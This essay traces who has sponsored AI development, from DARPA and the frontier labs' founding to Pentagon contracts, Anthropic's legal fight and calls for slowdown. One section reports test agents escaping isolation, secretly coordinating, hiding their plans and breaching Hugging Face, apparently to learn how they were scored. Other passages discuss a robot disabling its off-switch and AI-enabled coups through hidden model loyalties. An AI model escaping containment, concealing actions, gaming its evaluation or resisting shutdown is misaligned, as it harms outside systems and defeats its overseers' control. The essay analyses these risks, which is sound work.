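The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the workshop, without a request from any army, to find out how far machines could imitate learning and other features of intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, gave them $7,500.

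The US military soon began paying for AI research. The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, which is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later called DARPA, gave about $2 million to a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included its AI researchers. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the agency's computing office, preferred to pick able people and let them choose their own problems, so the Pentagon paid for the work without requesting any particular result. Congress restricted this in 1969 by requiring military research to have a direct military purpose.

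In 1983 DARPA did ask for specific machines. Under its Strategic Computing Initiative, it promised the army a vehicle that could drive itself across country, the air force a computer assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. The plan set dates and performance targets for machines that nobody yet knew how to build, which looks like command technology in McNeill's sense. Alex Roland, the historian who calls technological determinism a red herring, and Philip Shiman give a less simple account in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to pay for better chips and software and expected uses to follow. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on the three military projects, largely because he thought Congress would pay for them. Dornberger had written the requirements for his rocket for much the same reason. DARPA could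 also warn of falling behind Japan, which had started a national programme to build intelligent computers the year before.

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years and missed most of its military goals. In a 1985 test, the army's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at less than walking pace. It later drove faster but never became the planned scout, and the pilot's assistant never entered service. The navy did use some of the programme's planning software at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with advances in computing but not in machine intelligence. DARPA claimed that a program for scheduling transport in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid thirty years of its AI funding, but the agency depends on Congress for its budget and so has good reason to say this.

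DARPA's money and written requirements were not enough in 1983 because neither the computers nor the methods were ready. Physicists in 1941 could calculate that a bomb would work, but DARPA had no comparable grounds for expecting its vehicle to work.

The developers of neural networks, the method that eventually worked, had several sponsors. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading developer, left the United States for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on Pentagon money. Canadian public funds supported him there. In 2012 he and two students produced a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than any rival program. They trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games, so people who bought games had in effect paid for much of the hardware development. Google bought the three researchers' small company the next year. Because his work had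 obvious peaceful uses, Hinton could refuse military money and continue his research more easily than a warhead designer could.

### Founders who thought AI could be catastrophic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. The following year Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Their early investors included Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who also feared AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders made it a condition of the sale that nobody would use their work for military purposes.

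Google's lead worried other people who already thought AI dangerous. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would belong to the world through a non-profit but would pay its researchers like start-up staff if it succeeded. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent him a plan to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

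The emails became public in 2024 as part of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so a party to the dispute chose which ones to release. But Altman and Musk wrote them before the dispute began, so they are better evidence of motive than Gatling's letter about his gun, which he wrote long after inventing it.

Altman was applying the argument from replaceability to a whole company. If Google was going to build the technology anyway, holding back would achieve nothing, and a more careful builder might make it safer. Szilard had reasoned similarly about Germany, but he took his fears to governments. Altman looked for private donors, although he borrowed the name of a government project. He also offered a financial reward, so he evidently did not expect enough researchers to join out of fear alone.

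Every company founded to make AI safer also gives the others a new competitor, which weakens this argument. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million. Google announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Without OpenAI, someone else would probably have built such systems, but perhaps not so quickly.

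Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), still defended the decision to build. He wrote that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that the probability of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and is not fixed. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds it, and an engineer who joins a careless company cannot excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

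The founders feared what AI might do, but they needed investors' money to pay for computers. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but donors gave its non-profit only about $130 million. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, wrote to its leaders that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a company that could take investment and received $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Amazon and Google later put billions into Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls that the largest sum any company has raised in a stock market listing.

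Some of the investors are states. An Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. They bought shares in existing companies, as they might have in a bank, although they may also have hoped for access to the technology.

| Role | Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Frontier AI companies, 2010–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | University researchers and DARPA's managers | University and company researchers |
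| Sponsor | DARPA | Donors and investors, then large technology companies, customers and shareholders |
| Builder | Universities and military contractors | The companies' own staff |
| User | The armed services, to a small extent | The public, businesses and governments |

### Defence contracts and data centres

In July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI worth up to $200 million each, or up to $800 million in total. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is about 900 times the maximum value of the four contracts.

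That ratio gives a rough idea of who has the money, but the two sums aren't directly comparable. The $200 million is a ceiling, and OpenAI's contract runs for two years, whereas the companies planned to spend their $725 billion in one. Adjusting for this would widen the gap. But the companies' capital spending also covers Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the four contracts are only part of the Pentagon's AI spending. Its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and some of its other AI spending is secret. Only Google, through its parent Alphabet, is on both lists of companies, although Amazon and Microsoft build data centres that Anthropic and OpenAI rent.

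The Pentagon was buying a service, while the technology companies were investing in equipment to serve all their customers, so it is fairer to compare the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic's sales. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, gives Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which estimates a year's sales from current ones, as $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in a single year, this would have been about 0.4 percent of the May figure. The only other federal contract Harris and Cho found in the public database was worth $18,960.

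A small customer can still matter to a company. The SS accounted for less than 2 percent of Topf's turnover, yet the oven department worked hard to keep it as a customer. Defence work can also bring security clearances, prestige and goodwill in Washington, none of which is counted in the value of a contract. The figures do show, however, that the frontier AI companies don't depend on the Pentagon's orders to keep going.

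### Project Maven

The Pentagon was asking for AI well before AI companies had chatbots to sell. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven to find objects such as vehicles in drone footage, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. It looked for companies that could do this, and Google took a contract. When this became widely known in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

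The protest changed Google's behaviour, but Maven continued. The Pentagon turned to other companies, including Palantir, a data-analysis firm with no such objections. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's refusal did keep one of the strongest AI developers out of weapons work for several years, at least under its own rules, though the company went on selling cloud computing to the Pentagon.

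In February 2025 Google dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Hassabis, who had once made DeepMind's sale conditional on no military use, helped write the explanation. OpenAI had already removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That June, Harris and Cho note, Anthropic stated that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks.

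So all the companies had become willing to do military work by the time the Pentagon signed the contracts of 2025. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts as agreements to develop military prototypes for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". These were real, dated requests, but the models the companies were to adapt had been on public sale for about two years. The explanation that AI was built on request therefore fits the military versions but not the underlying technology.

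### Anthropic's two refusals

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to expand these agreements and deploy the models across its classified networks. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that the surveillance would violate a fundamental right. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance worse.

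*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the models available for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon had a serious argument, because in a democracy elected officials and courts decide what the military may do, and a commander cannot easily plan an operation around software whose maker might object to it. But a company can normally choose what it sells, and "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not caught up with the technology. For example, watching millions of people used to take so many officials that few governments could afford it, but an AI system could do it cheaply before any law specifically prohibits it.

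On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. He issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts six days later.

In California, a federal judge provisionally blocked one of the designations on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. According to Harris and Cho, she found that the department had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech, its Fifth Amendment right to due process, and the law on how agencies make decisions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), writes that she saw the designation as an attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI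 policy.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case required a hostile motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But it read the 2018 Act as requiring only that the secretary's judgement be reasonable. The government had shown that Anthropic's model, Claude, refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the company had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority accepted the department's concern that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the 2018 Act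 also required malicious intent.

The evidence was weaker than the result suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was deployed, and that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier is a possible risk, so the secretary has wide discretion over which to exclude.

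Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company and called the process a sham, because Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal decision. They also warned that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

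The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. His evidence was three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, a small number to predict from. The rehearing request was apparently still pending in early December.

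### Who took the work

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, Harris and Cho report. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, including everything that ran on Palantir's Maven system. He said soldiers there preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He also called it a mistake to have relied on one company's model.

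Michael had ordered the change, so he was unlikely to call it a failure. Vincent also quotes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and uses it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's unclassified platform rather than to its models, so this does not show that Claude was better. Still, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace a supplier it had used throughout its classified work. A customer who needs a good model rather than the best one can replace a builder of frontier AI.

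Anthropic could replace its customer too. It claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has tested that figure. But its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and some users uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Armstrong's company had to look for foreign armies to sell to when it lost its government contract in 1863, whereas Anthropic already had civilian customers, some of whom apparently liked it better for refusing.

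The government also put pressure on Anthropic through the Commerce Department, which told the company on 12 June to keep its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, and restored them after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The government had paid for almost none of the models' development but could still decide who could use them, much as British and American courts had let their countries' navies take control of torpedoes.

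Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. On 1 December the company opened Mythos 5.2, a model for cybersecurity, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that organisations in an earlier trial said they had found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Anthropic did not publish how many were serious or how many had been fixed. Attackers could also use such a tool to find flaws, which is why the company limits access and presumably also why security agencies want it.

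### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

When the Pentagon could write its own request to OpenAI, it asked for a version of the company's technology that would turn down the military's instructions as rarely as possible. An expanded form of the 2025 contract, labelled P00003, called for "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained this and other contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and published them in September 2026.

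OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that this wording was in the contract they signed. OpenAI says the department proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Biddle gives several reasons to doubt the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February records their agreement to an expanded version with the same label. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. A few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to look into it.

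None of this settles whether OpenAI agreed, since a clerk could have released the wrong file, or two successive texts could carry the same label. But OpenAI confirmed in its own explanation that the Pentagon asked. The department specified how seldom the product should object to its user, whereas armed forces have usually specified what a weapon should do to an enemy, such as the twelve shots a minute that the Admiralty wanted in 1881. The request makes sense for a commander, and for the same reason it would remove a safeguard against one who gives an unlawful order.

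OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits cover both uses that Anthropic had refused. Either the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requesting, or the contract's wording leaves it more room than OpenAI's summary suggests. The Pentagon may also have objected mainly to Anthropic's way of negotiating and its public criticism, as the California judge's ruling implies. Outsiders can't tell because much of the contract is redacted.

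### Chinese military purchasing

American officials and company heads often point to China to justify developing AI quickly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers. But most of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and many of these were fairly young. The Chinese government has urged civilian firms to work for the military for years, and it seems to be partly succeeding.

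Private companies' share may be lower than this suggests. The military does not publish its most secret purchases, which probably go to trusted state firms, and counting awards gives a small software order the same weight as a large weapons project.

An award normally follows a tender in which a military unit describes what it needs, so these awards were responses to requests for particular systems. The general-purpose models that such systems can run on have a different history. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund, founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. Like the Pentagon, the Chinese army was ordering applications of models that a private company had already built and that anybody could use.

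### Calls for slower development

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, mainly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that summer. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where necessary. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which he expected to be much harder.

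Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk posted "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker commitment, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released.

Critics thought that the warnings served the companies' own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but also thinks that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares and had talked of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf mainly objects to letting such a company decide how the industry should regulate itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the more cynical view that the essay was marketing for the share sale, but chooses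 to take Amodei's worries at face value. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and an agreement to slow down would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began. *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, from Outlook India, points out that the same companies were still raising money to build more capable systems.

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused him of hype and of seeking rules that favour his company. He could have a financial interest in the warning and still believe it, so what the company gave up is better evidence of his motives than what he says. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic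 looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The article takes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. The 14-day wait looks more like a gesture, but the training delay is a real sacrifice in a race that moves this fast, and more than a marketing campaign required.

Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Trump told journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

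Alberto compares the episode to Oppenheimer confronting Truman. The comparison is only partly right, because the government owned the atomic bomb and the scientists could only plead with it. Amodei, Altman and Musk run the companies that build frontier AI and could slow down without asking the president. But they cannot be sure their rivals would follow, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products might break competition law unless the government approved it. Trump's refusal therefore kept the race going, although he did not have to order or pay for any of it.

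He did set up a new AI body, Super Intelligence Force, and on 4 October named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its purposes include preventing misuse of the technology by foreign states and criminals, protecting American leadership in AI, and advising on rules that encourage innovation "without burdensome regulation". The last two aims assume that development continues at full speed.

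The administration has asked the companies for some precautions, and in late September six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates for carrying it out. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying. None of these measures limits how quickly the companies may make their models more capable.

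## Which people or organisations would build a dangerous AI

Some critics think nobody would build a dangerous AI, because only a fool would want one. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful and impossible to switch off, and advises, "Don't build one." Sponsors paid for weapons because the weapons hurt somebody else. An AI its makers could not control might hurt them first, so it is fair to ask who would pay for it.

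### The objection that nobody would be so foolish

Pinker is confident partly because he sees intelligence as the ability to find the means to an end, which does not supply the end itself. He argues that humans like to dominate each other because natural selection made them competitive, and that machines were not shaped this way. He also thinks that stories in which an AI destroys the world by taking its instructions too literally are self-refuting. They assume that engineers brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine would foolishly put it in charge untested, and that a machine able to rearrange matter could not work out what somebody meant. Finally, he points to the safety culture of rich countries, where deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since the early twentieth century.

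Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Researchers argued about the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun wrote there that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He added that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such".

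This objection doesn't depend on people being wise, because self-interest would be enough to stop them from building an AI they couldn't control. A company that lost control of its product would lose its customers and face lawsuits, and a general would have no use for a weapon that didn't follow orders.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun with a small mathematical model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Call the reward 1 and the chance of being switched off p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot to protect itself.

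Zador answered that attacking people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent. If pressing the button brings an expected loss of c, the robot gains only when p is greater than c. Russell's model therefore proves that a harmful action can be the best one when designers leave something out of the goal, but we cannot use it to estimate how often they will make such an omission.

The two sides then argued about whether competent people would leave something important out of a system's goal. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that a company full of experts had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun argued that engineers make mistakes with every new technology and then correct them, as they did when they added seat belts to cars.

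Pinker's accident statistics also depend on people correcting mistakes. Deaths fell because governments and engineers learned from accidents, so people must have built many dangerous machines first. The statistics are a good reason to expect people to fix a dangerous technology, but not to expect them to avoid building it. They are less reassuring if the first serious accident might be too large to recover from. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who mediated the exchange, suspected that this was the real disagreement. He guessed that a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

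### Harm that somebody orders and harm that somebody tolerates

LeCun's remark about explicit design is true of most weapons. If a government commissioned an AI to cripple another country's power grid, the history of rockets and nerve agents would apply, because the sponsor would want the harm and choose the victims. An AI that is built to be useful but that its makers cannot control is a different case, because the sponsor asks for a capable system and the danger is a side effect.

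Leaded petrol is a closer precedent for that than any weapon. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell it, and in October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died of lead poisoning. The companies suspended sales, then resumed them after a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

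Drivers wanted smoother engines, and nobody wanted to poison children. The companies knew that the lead in petrol was toxic, but they made money from it while most of the harm fell on other people, slowly and in ways that were hard to prove. Nobody had to be unbelievably stupid for this to happen. It is reassuring that governments eventually removed the lead, although a dangerous AI might resist removal in a way that lead could not.

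In *TASRA*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable and whether they intended the harm. They ask, in order, whether one identifiable group created the technology, whether it expected a major effect on society, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. Each answer either assigns the case to a type or leads to the next question, so every case is assigned a type.

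| Type | What happens | A comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Systems from many makers do harm together, and no single maker is accountable | The "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs briefly wiped over $1 trillion off American shares |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The makers expected no large effect | Robert Morris's worm of 1988 |
| 3. Worse than expected | The makers expected a large effect and thought it would be good | Facebook's maximising of clicks |
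| 4. Willful indifference | The makers foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect | Leaded petrol |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | People with no state behind them intended harm | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin |
| 6. State weaponization | A state intended harm | The V-2 |

The flash crash is Critch and Russell's own example. Azeem Azhar (2026) argues in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* that the Morris worm did so much damage because it worked too well, a point that fits Critch and Russell's second type.

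Only types 5 and 6 involve harm that somebody ordered, and most of the history of weapons belongs there. The taxonomy doesn't show which type is most likely. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described by other researchers, records who or what they hold responsible for each. They consistently attribute malicious use to humans acting on purpose. For risks from several AI systems interacting, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 32 percent of the entries. These results reflect what researchers have written and don't predict what will happen, but they do show that experts haven't settled who or what is responsible when nobody meant any harm.

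A system can also move from type 3 to type 4 without any change to its code, because the types differ in what the system's makers expected. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily call a disaster a surprise, as a company that had never considered the danger could, because several of them warned about it before they started or while they were building.

### The attack on Hugging Face

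In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

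OpenAI's first account of the attack involved two models. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts that in late August a longer investigation found some 1,200 agents had been communicating on message boards they had set up without permission. They used the boards to plan the attack and try to hide it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of them took part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

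OpenAI wanted agents that were good at hacking and was measuring how good they were, but nobody there told them to attack Hugging Face. The company sponsored and built the agents, yet no person decided to use them this way. That has few parallels in the history of weapons. Even at Nagasaki, which was bombed without a new order from Truman, officials had chosen the targets.

People drew different lessons from the attack. Bengio called it a "wake-up call" and expected more such cases if development continued as before. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to calling an agent reckless. She argued that a system's deceptive behaviour is evidence about the company's testing and containment, and that talk of what a model "wants" lets the company treat a business decision as a technical misfortune. Eoin Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls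 of AI narratives* that OpenAI had simply not restricted the agents properly, and that frightened commentators repeated a story that makes the industry's products sound powerful.

Dignum is right about responsibility, and her argument is compatible with Bengio's alarm, because a company can be fully to blame for a system it failed to control. Higgins gives a reason to doubt that the agents had extraordinary abilities. But one would expect an attack that nobody ordered to result from poor restrictions, and Pinker's argument assumes that people capable of building such systems will restrict them. According to The Nation, two companies besides OpenAI then disclosed break-ins by their agents, Anthropic at four companies and Meta at one.

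The attack did not cause mass harm, so it is not an example of a dangerous AI in the full sense. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, which is an informed impression rather than a measurement. These agents were built on language models and did not need human-level intelligence to break into a company. That holds even if LeCun is right that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, a view he still maintains, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

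### A state seeking military or political advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a state would want AI that others should fear. No authority protects states from each other, so each tries to stay at least as strong as its rivals. Very capable AI might give a state a cyberweapon that could disable a country's infrastructure, or a way to locate the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. A state that alone had superintelligence could also speed up every other kind of military research.

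The evidence for this motive is strong. It is close to Truman's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb, and both the Pentagon and the Chinese army are already buying AI. The evidence that a state would build the underlying models itself is weaker, because so far governments have bought what companies had already made. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that powerful corporations are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". (Wang was running a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon at the time, so he had an interest in governments seeing AI as a military matter.)

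The best objection is that a state wants weapons it can control, and that its rivals will act to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues make the second point themselves. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

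Their historical examples give this mixed support. Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Stuxnet is a better precedent for sabotage, although it delayed Iran's programme rather than ending it. The threat of sabotage also works only if rivals can tell a project aimed at dominance from an ordinary commercial one, which is difficult when the same data centres serve both. Fear of sabotage could also persuade a government to hurry or hide its work.

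A ruler might also want AI for use at home. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued that AI helping a small group gain power over everyone else was a more likely danger than AI against humanity, and warned that robot soldiers could stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of the soldiers and officials, someone seizing power would no longer need their cooperation.

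The Forethought paper identifies three things that would make such a coup easier. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model that others install throughout the government or the army. Or a few people could have sole access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan the coup. The plotters could be heads of state, military officers or executives of an AI company. The executives would have the easiest access to the AI.

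An AI used to carry out a coup would be working exactly as the person who ordered it intended. Individual engineers who refused to work on weapons did little to stop most of those built in the past two centuries, but soldiers have sometimes stopped coups by refusing orders in large numbers. That makes the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" worrying, whatever OpenAI finally signed. Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, and a plotter would first need armed forces that depended heavily on it. Other officials and companies would presumably have capable AI too, so such a coup is most plausible where one group is far ahead of everybody else or where nobody else can inspect the models.

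### A company serving customers and investors

It is easy to imagine a company building a dangerous AI, because companies have built nearly all frontier models so far. They make their models more capable and more independent because customers will pay for that and competitors are doing the same. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, expected this before most of today's agents existed. He suggested banning autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and companies have since built a large business selling them.

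Bengio compares an uncontrolled AI to a corporation. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, but it cannot easily measure that, so it tells them to make a profit within the law. Some profit in ways that do no good, such as polluting and paying the fine, and powerful ones lobby to change the law. In the 2019 Facebook exchange, the AI researcher Richard Mallah worried that people would have strong incentives to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

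Critch and Russell illustrate this with a story about a fictional company where no one intends harm. The company's automated system learns to gain users by causing them problems that only the company's products solve. Some employees complain, but they are not powerful enough to stop it, and there is never a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing, because nobody understands the system well enough to prove what it is doing.

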